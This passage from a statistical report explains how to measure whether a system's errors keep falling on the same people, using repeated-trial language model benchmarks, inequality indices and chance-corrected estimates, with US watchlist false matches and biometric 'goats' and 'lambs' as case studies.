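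Random halves can't distinguish a lasting difference from a temporary one, because both may include occasions from the same bad week. The total counts can't distinguish them either. Hjort fitted a second model to the Saxon families, in which all families had the same probabilities but each child was slightly more likely to have the same sex as the previous one, with a correlation of only 0.044 between successive children. This model fitted the totals as well as the beta-binomial did, with a misfit score of 13.2 compared with 13.6, while the plain binomial scored 159. Birth order could have distinguished the two models, but the Saxon data contained only totals. In an AI system, a wrong file entry can create a similar dependence by making the next error more likely.

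Dated records can separate these explanations. If people have fixed individual error rates, the correlation between a person's errors on two occasions is the same however far apart the occasions are. If each occasion affects only the next, the correlation falls quickly with distance, for example from 0.3 between neighbouring occasions to 0.09 at two steps and 0.03 at three. An analyst can therefore check whether errors in January still predict errors in June.

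Decisions from the later period need to be based on new measurements. The hiring vendor in Bommasani and colleagues' study, pymetrics, scored applicants on online games and reused the stored results for 330 days. If it rejected an applicant in March and again in May, both rejections were real, but they came from one session of play, so they are weak evidence that a new session would lead to the same result.

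### What repeated-trial benchmarks add

Developers of language models can repeat a question as often as they like, but a log of real use rarely contains such repeats. The main score for repeated runs is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. For a task that succeeds c times in n runs, *τ-bench* estimates it as C(c, k) / C(n, k). With five successes in six runs and k = 4, the estimate is 5/15, or 33%. Raising the observed success rate of 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but by Jensen's inequality this method overestimates pass^k on average.

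Comparing pass^k with the value expected by chance can suggest that failures repeat on the same tasks, even when pass^k falls as k grows. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early τ-bench result in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on one attempt and 25% on eight attempts in a row. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, only about 2% of tasks would have succeeded all eight times. The successes were therefore largely concentrated on some tasks and the failures on others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends this comparison because a large gap between pass^k and the kth power of the single-attempt rate shows that the attempts are not independent trials with one shared success rate. Some benchmarks also have enough repeats to estimate ρ. For example, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports on 507 business tasks with 20 runs of each.

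*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average was 86% when a family counted as passed only if the model answered all four variants correctly on four tries each.

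The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on families. If it had failed independently on 2.2% of tries, it would have passed about 70% of families, since 0.978¹⁶ is 0.70. Its score for getting the same question right four times was 97.5%, so it failed a few questions almost every time and the rest almost never. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall on families to questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half to answers that varied between tries.

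The same failures look much less concentrated when grouped by family. Among the top 12 models, the intraclass correlation within families was only 0.09 to 0.20, so failing one variant was a weak sign that a model would fail the others. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families, compared with the 77.4% expected if results on the variants were independent. The difficulty usually came from a particular wording or picture rather than the skill the family was meant to test, and different models often failed the same variant. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three had 11 in total.

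Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, define retention as the share of initially correct answers that stay correct in every later presentation of the question. They gave 1,700 exam questions to two versions of Jev, a commercial model that chooses among supplied options, and presented the options in eight orders. Accuracy stayed near 50% and varied by less than two percentage points, but 27% to 28% of the initially correct answers became wrong at least once.

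This loss also needs a baseline. When Song and colleagues sent the same questions eight times without changing the order, Jev lost about 9% of its initial successes, so reordering accounts for roughly 18 of the 27 or 28 points. Accuracy doesn't reflect these changes because gains offset losses. When the options were reversed, one version lost 113 correct answers and gained 120. McNemar's test, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses to compare the same tasks in two settings, would also miss the changes because it checks whether losses and gains are unequal, and here they are nearly equal.

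Retention tracks only the questions answered correctly at first, so it leaves out those most relevant to error concentration. On about 38% of the questions, Jev gave the same wrong answer in all eight requests with the order unchanged. A study of people would also need the reverse measure, the share of people initially failed by a system who are then failed on every later occasion.

All of these benchmarks include repeated results for the same question but not for the same person. An intraclass correlation for questions therefore doesn't estimate the correlation for people, which could be higher or lower depending on which questions each person asks.

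### Is independence too easy to reject?

Critics argue that the independence baseline is bound to fail because some cases are harder than others for any system. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much this matters for claims that language models make the same mistakes, using 72 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions. They found strong correlations between the models' results beyond what baselines that allowed only for each model's accuracy would predict. When they also estimated the difficulty of each question, using a method from educational testing called item response theory, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

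They also prove that a sufficiently rich baseline can explain away any pattern, because some set of hidden difficulties would make the systems independent of one another whatever the results. In the worked example, suppose the analyst uses a baseline in which a quarter of the 1,000 people are "hard" and have 3.5 times the average error rate. The expected number of people with five or more errors is then about 66. The 40 in the log look reassuringly few, but only because the baseline already includes the concentration of errors that the analyst wanted to measure.

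To reproduce the shared failures of commercial systems, Toups and colleagues had to assume figures similar to those in that example, with about a quarter of the inputs roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as the average. They still prefer independence as the main baseline because it is neutral about what counts as hard. An image may be hard for one kind of model and easy for another, or for a person, so correcting for difficulty means choosing whose judgment of difficulty to use. Their checks indicate that difficulty plays a partial role. Commercial systems still shared more failures than independence predicts on pictures of faces where the human annotators agreed about the emotion, but the excess disappeared on skin images that two dermatologists had both classified correctly.

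A second experiment by Jo and colleagues supports the point about perspective. When they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed not to share errors, because the method classed the questions they all missed as hard. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies to the estimate. The same could happen with people. If nearly everyone in a sample has an accent that a speech recogniser handles badly, the words it gets wrong will look like hard words.

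The test does not always reject independence. Bommasani and colleagues rejected it for the applicants whom pymetrics screened, but not for an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies (p = 0.69). The experiment gives only limited support for independence, because the experimenters had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, which left employers little to agree on, and because Bommasani and colleagues had to treat similar résumés as one applicant. It does not show that independence would hold for real applicants without a shared algorithm.

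Jo and colleagues advise analysts to decide on theoretical grounds what the baseline may account for, then to compare several reasonable baselines. For repeated errors on people, comparison with the independence baseline shows whether errors keep falling on the same people, whatever the reason. Adding task effects shows whether this would still happen if everyone brought the same tasks. Person effects don't belong in the baseline, because they are what the analyst is trying to measure. If the 40 people in the example stand out against the first baseline but not the second, the next step is to find out why their tasks are harder. Each of them has still experienced at least five errors, and the difficulty of their tasks doesn't reduce the harm. Toups and colleagues make the same point about applicants whom every employer rejects.

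## Choose a figure that reports how concentrated the errors are

A test against the independence baseline shows that errors keep falling on the same people, but not how badly those people are affected. The intraclass correlation, which was 0.1 for the log in the previous section, measures how strong the pattern is but doesn't describe what any individual experiences. Economics, finance and criminology offer several figures that describe that experience better, and each measures something different.

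We can compare them on the same log, which has 1,000 people with 20 occasions each and 1,000 errors in all. The previous section's table shows how many people had up to four errors. Of the 40 people with five or more, 20 had five, eight had six, four had seven, and the other eight had 8, 8, 9, 9, 11, 12, 12 and 17.

### Figures about the worst-served people

The tail share is the fraction of all errors that falls on the worst-served 1% or 5% of people. In the log, the ten people with the most errors had 100, or 10% of the total, and the top 50 had 302, or 30.2%. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (2024) uses a top 1% share to describe how unequally Twitter users receive engagement, and counts everyone at or above the 99th percentile. Four people in the log tie at that boundary with seven errors each, so this rule would include 12 people and 114 errors.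 Ties like this are common when counts are small, and a report should state how it handles them.

A percentile gives the error rate of one person in a ranking from best served to worst. The 900th of the 1,000 people has three errors in 20 occasions, so the 90th percentile is 15%. The 99th percentile is 35%. *WILDS* reports results for its reviewers this way, following a custom in federated learning, where many users' devices train a model together. These percentiles show how high the error rate gets before the worst-served 10% or 1% of people, but not how high it gets among them. Both would stay the same if the person with 17 errors had errors on all 20 occasions.

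Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, fills that gap by averaging over the whole tail. The worst-served 1% have an average error rate of 50%, and the worst-served 5% an average of 30.2%. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) applies the measure to groups, with a setting that runs from the average over all groups to the single worst one. It works equally well for individuals, and it is tied to the tail share:

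average error rate in the tail = tail share × overall error rate / size of the tail

For the worst 1%, that is 10% × 5% / 1% = 50%. (For the worst 5% the share and the average are the same number only because the overall error rate happens to be 5% too.)

The share of people with at least k failures is the easiest figure to explain to the public. In the log, 4% of people had five or more. This figure suits cases where the kth failure has a consequence, such as a locked account. But it grows with use, so it can't be used to compare a system that people use daily with one they use twice a year.

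### Inequality indices

The Gini coefficient, best known from statistics on income, takes in everyone instead of only the tail. With yᵢ as person i's number of errors and N as the number of people, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ yᵢ)

The Gini coefficient, G, is half the average difference between two people's error counts, divided by the mean count. It is 0 if everyone has the same number of errors and close to 1 if one person has them all. In the log, two people's counts differ by 1.45 errors on average and the mean is one error, so G is 0.72.

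Generalized entropy indices are a family with an adjustable setting, α. Speicher and colleagues define them, for any α other than 0 or 1, as

E = (1 / (Nα(α − 1))) × Σᵢ [(yᵢ / μ)ᵅ − 1]

where μ is here the mean number of errors. A higher α gives the worst-served people more weight. At α = 2 the index is half the variance divided by the squared mean, which is 1.38 for the log. *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023), a survey, also gives the forms for α = 1, known as the Theil index, and α = 0. The last of these averages logarithms, so it has no finite value for error counts when anyone has zero errors, as 563 people do here.

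The advantage of this family over the Gini is that it splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. The analyst gets the between-group part by replacing each person's errors with their group's mean and recalculating the index. Suppose the log covers 500 women with 600 errors and 500 men with 400, which gives error rates of 6% and 4%. The between-group part is ½ × [½(1.2² − 1) + ½(0.8² − 1)] = 0.02, less than 2% of the total of 1.38. Almost all the inequality is among the women and among the men. Some of this is luck, though, because chance differences between people mostly average out over a group of 500 and so add almost entirely to the within-group part.

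These indices can mislead in two ways. First, they are relative, so they would stay the same if every person's error rate doubled. Second, they depend on whether the analyst counts errors or successes. Speicher and colleagues apply their index to the benefits people receive, and a reader might naturally do the same with correct answers. The differences between people would be just as large, but the mean would be 19 successes instead of one error, and the Gini would drop from 0.72 to 0.04. A low Gini for accuracy is therefore not evidence that errors are evenly spread.

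### What chance alone does to these figures

Suppose all 1,000 people had the same 5% error rate. Over 20 occasions each, chance would still leave about 26% with two or more errors, and those people would have 62% of all the errors. The Gini would be 0.51. At a uniform error rate of 1% it would be 0.83, because most people would have no errors and a few would have one or two. So the raw Gini rises as a system becomes more accurate, even if everyone has the same error rate.

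Some research on biometric systems, which recognise people by their bodies or behaviour, uses the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated errors are. *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication* (2017) proposed it as an extra measure because systematic errors, which let an attacker escape detection indefinitely, do more damage than random ones. Using 16 data sets, it found that some features lower the average error rate while making systematic errors more common. *SoK* (2025), on recognising people from the way they disturb Wi-Fi signals, reports Ginis above 0.6 for some models. It interprets high values as a sign that errors are not random and suggests that tuning a model for average precision may widen the gaps between users. That may well be true, but a raw Gini can't establish it, because the figure rises as errors become rarer, even if they fall at random. This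 matters less when each user makes many attempts. With 1,000 attempts each and a uniform error rate of 5%, chance would produce a Gini of only about 0.08.

Criminologists had the same problem when they measured how much of a city's crime occurs on a few streets. In *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*, Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar (2020) give the example of New York, which has about 120,000 street segments and 300 homicides a year. Even if every homicide happened on a different segment, 0.25% of segments would account for all of them. One proposed fix is to leave out segments without any crime, which is like leaving out people without errors. Chalfin and colleagues show that this reduces the overstatement of concentration but usually leaves a substantial part of it.

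### Remove the part due to chance

Chalfin and colleagues' remedy is to assign the crimes to streets at random, measure the resulting concentration, and compare it with the real one. The shuffling procedure from the previous section does the same for errors. In the log, the worst-served 5% have 30.2% of the errors, compared with 16.9% expected by chance, and the Gini coefficient is 0.72, compared with 0.51 by chance.

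This comparison shows how far the log departs from chance, but the difference between the two Ginis doesn't measure the inequality in people's underlying error rates. The difference here is 0.21, while the Gini of those underlying rates is probably about 0.64, because the effects of luck and of real differences between people don't add up on this scale.

Subtraction does work with variances. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) uses the fact that if a person has y errors in n occasions, C(y, k) / C(n, k) is an unbiased estimate of pᵏ, the chance of k errors in a row. τ-bench applies the same formula to successes. For k = 2 and n = 20, the estimate is y(y − 1)/380, and its average over the people in the log is 0.00724. Subtracting the square of the overall error rate, 0.0025, leaves 0.00474 as the variance of the individual error rates. The square root is 6.9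 percentage points, the same as under the beta-binomial model, but this correction for chance requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

A tail figure requires the distribution of error rates across people, which an analyst can estimate even when no single person's rate is clear. Tian and colleagues illustrate this with a large set of coins, each tossed twice, which is too few tosses to tell whether any one coin is fair. If a quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter tails twice and half once each way, nearly all the coins must be fair, because biased ones would produce more matching pairs. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) traces this kind of estimation problem to work in the 1960s by Lord, who wanted to know how ability was distributed among people taking a test.

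Tian and colleagues estimate the averages of p, p², p³, up to pⁿ, then compute the distribution that best matches them. With enough people, the error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, rather than 1/√n as with the raw rates. They also prove that for any method, there are populations for which the expected error exceeds 1/(4n), however many people the log contains. With 20 occasions per person, this limit is 1.25 percentage points, averaged over people. With five occasions, it is 5 points, as large as the error rate in the example.

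The alternative is to assume a shape for the distribution of underlying rates. In *Reducing bias in estimates for the law of crime concentration*, Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to crime rates and calculate the concentration from it. They tested this on 1,000 simulated places where the worst 5% had a true share of about 22% of crime. The share calculated from raw counts started near 100% and approached the true value only after several thousand crimes, whereas the share from the fitted distribution was close after a few hundred. *Is crime concentrated or are we simply using the wrong metrics?* (2019) reviews this approach and another that calculates a Gini coefficient from estimated rates. For speech recognition, *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (2021) gives each speaker a random effect from a normal distribution and estimates its variance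 from the word errors. *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (2026) does the same for language models that take audio.

The beta distribution fitted in the previous section supplies the last column here.

| Figure | As counted in the log | By chance, if everyone has a 5% rate | Estimated for the underlying rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, worst-served 1% | 10.0% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
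| Share of errors, worst-served 5% | 30.2% | 16.9% | 27% |
| 90th percentile of error rate | 15% | 10% | 14% |
| 99th percentile of error rate | 35% | 20% | 32% |
| Average error rate, worst-served 1% | 50% | 21% | 38% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generalized entropy, α = 2 | 1.38 | 0.48 | 0.95 |

The figures for the worst 1% need the largest correction and depend most on the assumed shape of the distribution. They are based on only ten people, and a different curve with the same mean and variance could have a longer or shorter tail. *Audits as Evidence* (2019), for example, used replies to test applications to estimate how discrimination varies across employers, and found a strongly skewed distribution in which most firms barely discriminate and a few do so heavily.

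The fitted curve also improves the estimate for each person. Someone with y errors in the log has an expected error rate of (0.45 + y) / 29, which is 60% for the person with 17 errors, 19% for someone with five and 1.6% for someone with none. Their observed rates are 85%, 25% and 0%. By the same formula, the ten people with the most errors should fail on about 36% of their next occasions, down from 50%. An analyst with enough data can check this without a model by ranking people by their errors in one period and measuring their error rates in the next. This method shows whether last year's records identify the people who will do badly this year, which may be what a support team wants to know. It does not measure concentration, as Chalfin and colleagues point out when discussing a version by Hipp and Kim.

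### When accuracy rises and the worst-served people gain nothing

Suppose a system fails 50 of its 1,000 users 40% of the time and the other 950 users 4% of the time. An update cuts the error rate for the 950 to 1% and leaves the rate for the 50 at 40%. The table gives each figure calculated from the true error rates, without chance variation.

| Figure | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
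| Overall error rate | 5.8% | 2.95% |
| Share of errors, worst-served 1% | 6.9% | 13.6% |
| Share of errors, worst-served 5% | 34% | 68% |
| 90th percentile of error rate | 4% | 1% |
| 99th percentile of error rate | 40% | 40% |
| Average error rate, worst-served 5% | 40% | 40% |
| People with five or more failures in 20 occasions | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Generalized entropy, α = 2 | 0.91 | 4.15 |

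A vendor could correctly claim a fourfold improvement by quoting the 90th percentile, and a critic could correctly say that inequality had more than doubled by quoting the Gini. Yet nobody is worse off than before, and nothing has changed for the 50 people. The 99th percentile and the average over the worst 5% describe those 50 people's situation best, because both are absolute error rates taken from the high-error end of the ranking.

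The tail should be about the same size as the group with the high error rate. If only five of the 1,000 people had the 40% error rate, the 99th percentile would miss them, and the average over the worst 5% would be lowered by 45 people who are served well. Since nobody knows the group's size in advance, a sensible approach is to calculate the average for several tails, such as 1%, 5% and 10%, and to choose the headline figure before seeing the results.

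Tail shares and inequality indices are still useful for deciding what to repair next. After the update, 68% of the remaining errors fall on 50 people, so further work on the other 950 can remove at most 32% of those errors. But a relative figure should always appear with the overall error rate.

### What to report

Every figure also needs a margin of uncertainty, and the calculation has to treat people, not occasions, as the independent units. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to do this for an average when language model tests contain related questions. If sᵢ is the score on occasion i, s̄ the average score and n the total number of occasions, the clustered standard error is

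√(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different occasions for the same person. If a person's results are unrelated, the sum is about zero. If they are identical, each person counts as a single observation. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with an ordinary one of 0.44. Miller therefore advises reporting the number of clusters along with the number of questions. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes this calculation.

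A Gini or a tail average has no such simple formula, but an analyst can use the bootstrap, which draws a new sample from the data at random, with replacement, recalculates the figure and repeats this thousands of times. Each draw must take whole people with all their occasions. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, simulated two speech recognisers on 3,000 utterances in correlated blocks of 30. When they resampled single utterances, as few as 41% of the supposed 95% intervals contained the true difference between the systems. Resampling blocks raised this to between 94% and 96%. In recordings of real meetings, the correct standard error was more than twice the usual one. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) resamples whole users throughout, with 10,000 resamples, and averages errors within each of 200 users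 per data set before averaging across them.

Resampling people does not remove the small-count problem, because each person keeps the same error count, including the part due to chance. The interval around a raw Gini of 0.72 therefore still describes the wrong number. To get an interval for a corrected figure, the analyst must repeat the correction within every resample.

A minimal report on the log could look like this.

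| Item | Result | 95% interval, with people as the unit |
|---|---|---|
| People and occasions | 1,000 people, 20 occasions each, nobody excluded | |
| Overall error rate | 5.0% | 4.5% to 5.5% |
| Spread of individual error rates (standard deviation, corrected for chance) | 6.9 points | about 5.5 to 8 points |
| Average error rate of the worst-served 5% (from the fitted beta distribution) | 27%; 30% as counted, 17% by chance | about 22% to 32% |

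The intervals are large-sample approximations to bootstrap intervals. They are wide for a log of 20,000 occasions because the spread and the tail depend on only a few people. About half of the uncertainty in the spread comes from the one person with 17 errors, so that record is worth checking by hand before publication, in case the "person" is a shared account or a program that kept retrying.

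## Watchlists and identity checks: why the same person is stopped again

A watchlist check compares a person with a list of people whom an organisation wants to find. A false match wrongly identifies the person as someone on the list. If neither the person's details nor the list changes, the next check repeats the comparison and the mistake. Almost all of a watchlist's errors can therefore fall on the same people.

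### How one false match recurs

The US terrorist watchlist combines records from several agencies. The Terrorist Screening Center, which the FBI administers, began work on it in December 2003. *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how border officers and airlines used the list in its early years.

Suppose the list has an entry for a Daniel Morel, born in 1971, and an unconnected traveller is called Daniel Morell, born in 1972. A program compares the traveller's name with the entries and scores how alike they are. Agencies set it to return a broad range of possible matches, to allow for misspellings and transcription errors, so Morel's entry comes up. Staff can dismiss obvious mistakes by comparing birth dates, but a difference of one year might be a typing error, so they pass the case to their agency's intelligence centre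 and, if doubts remain, to the Terrorist Screening Center, which can consult classified files. The Screening Center replies that this is a different man, and the officer lets Morell go. At a border, the process can take several hours.

When Morell crosses again, the program receives the same name and finds the same entry. His error rate at this first step is 100%, while almost everyone else's is zero, so the intraclass correlation is close to 1. Results vary more at the later steps, because one officer may dismiss a match that another would refer. An analyst therefore has to say whether an "error" means a possible match, a referral or a long inspection.

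Agencies accept false matches because missing a terrorist could be far worse than delaying a traveller. If the list doesn't change, the same travellers are delayed each time, and people with certain names are more likely to be among them. In a late 2023 report, the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee note that many listed names have no standard English spelling, so one name can appear in several versions, which increases the chance of a wrong match. Muslim organisations have complained about false matches on common Arabic names, and most Sikh men share one surname and most Sikh women another. False matches can therefore be more common in some groups and also fall repeatedly on the same individuals.

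The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, found in tests in 2004 and 2005 that comparing other personal details as well as names could reduce misidentifications. It has since taken over the matching from the major airlines. But someone whose name and birth date both resemble an entry is still wrongly matched each time, so better matching may leave fewer people with an equally persistent problem. The watchlist has also grown, from 150,000 records in 2004 to about 1.8 million in November 2022, and any new entry can start a series of false matches for a traveller who had none before.

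### What the early counts show about repeats

Between December 2003 and January 2006, agencies sent the Terrorist Screening Center tens of thousands of possible matches, and about half turned out to be misidentifications. Border officers handled about 431 million crossings into the United States in fiscal 2005, so GAO thought misidentified people were probably a small fraction of everyone screened. GAO could not say how many there were, because agencies and airlines resolved many false matches themselves and had no statistics readily available. The center's figure also counts encounters, not people, so ten referrals might concern ten people or one person ten times.

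False stops can be a tiny share of all crossings and still fall repeatedly on the same small group of people. If 10,000 people each crossed ten times a year and officers wrongly stopped them every time, there would be 100,000 false stops, or about 0.02% of 431 million crossings.

Two figures in GAO's report bear on repeated stops. In February 2006, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began to mark its database whenever officers had stopped someone only because the person resembled a watchlist record. According to CBP officials, the agency had marked more than 10,300 such instances by September, which prevented more than 7,200 unnecessary inspections.

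Under the independence baseline, if false matches fell at random at the rate in the example above (one in 4,310 crossings), it would take about 31 million crossings to produce 7,200 of them. Each of the 10,300 travellers would have had to enter the country about 14 times a day for seven months. Even if false matches were ten times as common, each traveller would have had to enter more than once a day. The officials' figures therefore imply that the database kept matching the same people. They do not show how the repeats were spread, because 7,200 prevented inspections could mean one each for most of these travellers or dozens each for a few frequent crossers.

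### Override records and the Cleared List

GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) appears to describe the same CBP practice under the name "override record". When the screening center tells CBP that CBP has misidentified a traveller, CBP creates a record so that officers do not send that person for a longer inspection in future. In 2006 CBP used details it had collected at the first inspection, so the traveller did not have to do anything to get one.

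The TSA's Cleared List is for air travellers the agency has confirmed are not the people on its security lists. In 2006 travellers had to apply with a passport or three other identity documents. By December 2005 more than 30,000 people had applied, and the TSA had added the vast majority. Airlines did the checking at that time, using systems of differing quality, and some people complained that they still had trouble after following the procedure. Even when the list worked, passengers might still have to collect a boarding pass at the counter, although the wait was supposed to be shorter.

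Both records store the result of one investigation so that staff need not repeat it. They don't change the matching rule, and no one can create them until the first false match has happened. They also may not help if the watchlist later gains another entry that resembles the traveller.

### What redress counts can't show

Redress is a procedure for examining an error about a person and preventing it from recurring. For US travel screening, people apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). US citizens, nationals and permanent residents made roughly 20,000 inquiries between 7 December 2021 and 30 September 2023. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that 289 of these, or 1.5%, concerned the terrorist watchlist.

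| Outcome of the 289 inquiries | Number |
|---|---|
| No change to the person's watchlist status | 171 |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 |
| Misidentified, and never on the watchlist at the time | 21 |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of the watchlist | 9 |

The count of 21 misidentifications in those 22 months leaves out Americans who were falsely matched but never applied, and many whose problem an override record had already solved. It also doesn't show how often officers had stopped each of the 21 before they applied. The 30,000 applications of the early years covered different people and different procedures, so better matching can't explain all of the difference between the two figures.

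Official figures for the same programme can be hard to compare. The FBI told the Senate committee's staff that 710 US citizens and permanent residents had applied in fiscal years 2018 to 2022 and that 99 had come off the watchlist. GAO counted about 20,000 inquiries in less than two years. The FBI's figure is very unlikely to include every applicant, and may cover only cases related to the watchlist.

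It is also difficult to tell whether redress worked. Applicants usually receive a letter that neither confirms nor denies that they were on a list. They may also get a redress control number to enter when they book a flight. The number helps screeners distinguish them from someone else but doesn't guarantee that they will avoid further checks. Staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee counted at least 22 mechanisms that can lead to additional screening or a refusal to let someone travel. Most of the TSA's planned extra checks result from random selection. A single trip, with or without another search, therefore doesn't show whether a correction worked.

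Counting stops per traveller would show whether the same people are screened repeatedly, but the staff found that neither the TSA nor CBP collects the data to do this. They recommended that the department record every additional screening, including who was screened and why. An analyst could then exclude the random selections and test whether the rest fall on the same people, giving each traveller equal weight.

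### A false match is different from a wrongful listing

A person can be stopped repeatedly even if the matching never fails, because the list itself may be wrong. According to GAO, the information behind a listing may be inaccurate, an innocent traveller's details may have ended up in a suspect's record, or circumstances may have changed so that the listing is no longer justified. The 88 removals therefore can't all be counted as mistakes in the original listing.

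In *Ibrahim v. DHS*, which a federal court in California decided in 2014, an FBI agent had misread a form and put an innocent traveller on the No Fly List, which bars people from flights. When the traveller tried to fly, the identity check correctly matched them to the list. An accuracy test that treated the watchlist as correct would count every such stop as a success, even though the same person was wrongly stopped each time. Only a test of whether the listing was justified could find this error.

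| What is wrong | What recurs | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller resembles someone on the list | A false match | An override record or a place on the Cleared List |
| The traveller's details are in a suspect's record | A match with details that don't belong there | Correcting that record |
| The traveller is on the list without good reason | A correct match with an unjustified entry | Removal from the list |

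A remedy for one kind of error doesn't fix the other. An agency can't remove a misidentified traveller from a list on which that traveller never appeared, and a better matching program would only find a wrongly listed person more reliably. Errors can also persist in copies of the list. In 2019 the FBI reported sharing part of the watchlist with more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies and about 533 private organisations. In the Ibrahim case, the court ordered the government to check all its watchlists and databases for traces of the mistake.

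Credit files have also passed false matches to other organisations. TransUnion, a US credit bureau, sold lenders an alert that appeared when a customer's name matched one on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. TransUnion compared only first and last names. In 2011 a California dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after seeing such an alert.

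*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, a 2021 US Supreme Court case, concerned 8,185 people whose credit files contained a mistaken watchlist alert during a period of about seven months. The court held that the 1,853 whose reports had gone to potential creditors could sue over the alert, but the other 6,332 could not, because they had suffered no concrete harm. Both figures count people rather than the number of times an alert was sent, so someone who applied to five lenders with the same alert on file counts only once.

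### The "biometric menagerie"

Biometric checks compare faces, voices, irises or fingerprints instead of names, but they too can fail the same people repeatedly. Doddington and colleagues, who called hard-to-recognise speakers "goats", also named two types of speaker who cause false matches. A system easily mistakes "wolves" for other speakers, and easily mistakes other speakers for "lambs". Most speakers are "sheep", who cause no unusual trouble. *The Biometric Menagerie* (Yager and Dunstone, 2010) extended the scheme to biometric systems in general.

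An automatic passport gate may repeatedly reject a goat whose passport is genuine. *Watchlist Risk Assessment using Multiparametric Cost and Relative Entropy* (2020) describes an innocent traveller, a lamb, who resembles someone on a face watchlist, sets off a false alert and probably ends up seeking redress.

Using recordings from a 1998 US government evaluation, Doddington and colleagues found that the scores for all three types varied between speakers by more than chance would explain. Lambs tended slightly to be wolves as well (a correlation of about 0.26), but goats were no more likely than other speakers to be either. A system's false rejections and false matches may therefore fall on different people, so an analyst should measure separately how concentrated each type of error is.

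The most striking figure in that study is weaker evidence than it looks. The most goat-like quarter of speakers accounted for 75% of the misses, meaning failures to recognise the right speaker. This analysis covered only 39 speakers, with at most 420 attempts between them, and the system missed 1% of attempts, which implies only about four misses. The researchers had also ranked the speakers by the same scores that determined the misses, which made some concentration inevitable. Their tests on the scores are better evidence because they use every attempt, including the successful ones.

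Average figures therefore depend on who happens to be in the sample. In the previous year's evaluation, choosing different random sets of speakers changed the false alarm rate by a factor of nine while the miss rate stayed fixed.

### How stable are the types?

Later research found similar types in other biometric systems. *Empirical Studies of the Existence of the Biometric Menagerie* reports goats, lambs and wolves in a collection of face images, though the finding applies only to that collection. Evidence on whether a person remains a goat on another day or with another system supports the labels less strongly.

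Popescu-Bodorin, Balas and Motoc (2012), in *The Biometric Menagerie*, ran 12 tests on one set of iris images, combining two ways of encoding an iris, three sizes of code and two decision rules. Who counted as a goat or a wolf depended on the settings as well as the person. With one encoder, moving from the smallest code to the largest cut the equal error rate (the rate at which false rejections and false acceptances are equally common) from about 4% to 0.06%, which removed most of the errors that could have made anyone a goat or a wolf.

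They also objected that the labels describe stored images rather than people. A bad enrolment image can make a person look like a goat until someone replaces it. And when a system gives two people the same score regardless of the order in which it compares them, the score can't show which is the wolf and which is the lamb. They concluded that the right response to clusters of false matches is to recalibrate the system.

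That conclusion goes too far if it means that people don't differ. Suppose that a person's similarity scores vary between attempts with a standard deviation of 10, and that a gate accepts any score above 50. Someone who averages 80 fails about 0.1% of the time, and someone who averages 60 fails 16% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 40 reduces the second person's failure rate to about 2%, but causes more false matches. That person might no longer count as a goat, but still fails more often than the first, whose rate has fallen to about 0.003%. Doddington and colleagues thought that people probably fall along a continuum, which would also produce unsharp boundaries.

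Image quality is a more serious complication. *Can Facial Uniqueness be Inferred from Impostor Scores?* (2013) tested four face recognition systems and found that pose, blur and noise affected how strongly a face matched other people's. It cites an earlier study of one system in which a person's place in the menagerie changed easily with the lighting. A commuter who fails every morning at one badly lit gate might pass at any other. A test must follow the same people over several days and under several cameras to find lasting differences between them.

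Some ways of assigning the labels also guarantee that some people will get them. *Watchlist Risk Assessment using Multiparametric Cost and Relative Entropy* labels the most extreme 2.5% of people, or 15 of the 568 in its data. A rule like this labels the same proportion of people as goats in any population, even one in which people differ only by luck. The number of goats is therefore not evidence that errors are concentrated on certain people. Individual error rates, corrected for chance, are more informative. According to the same paper, the types are unstable and each kind of biometric has its own, so someone whose face a system keeps rejecting may have no trouble with fingerprints.

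### Repeated rejection and the effect of retries

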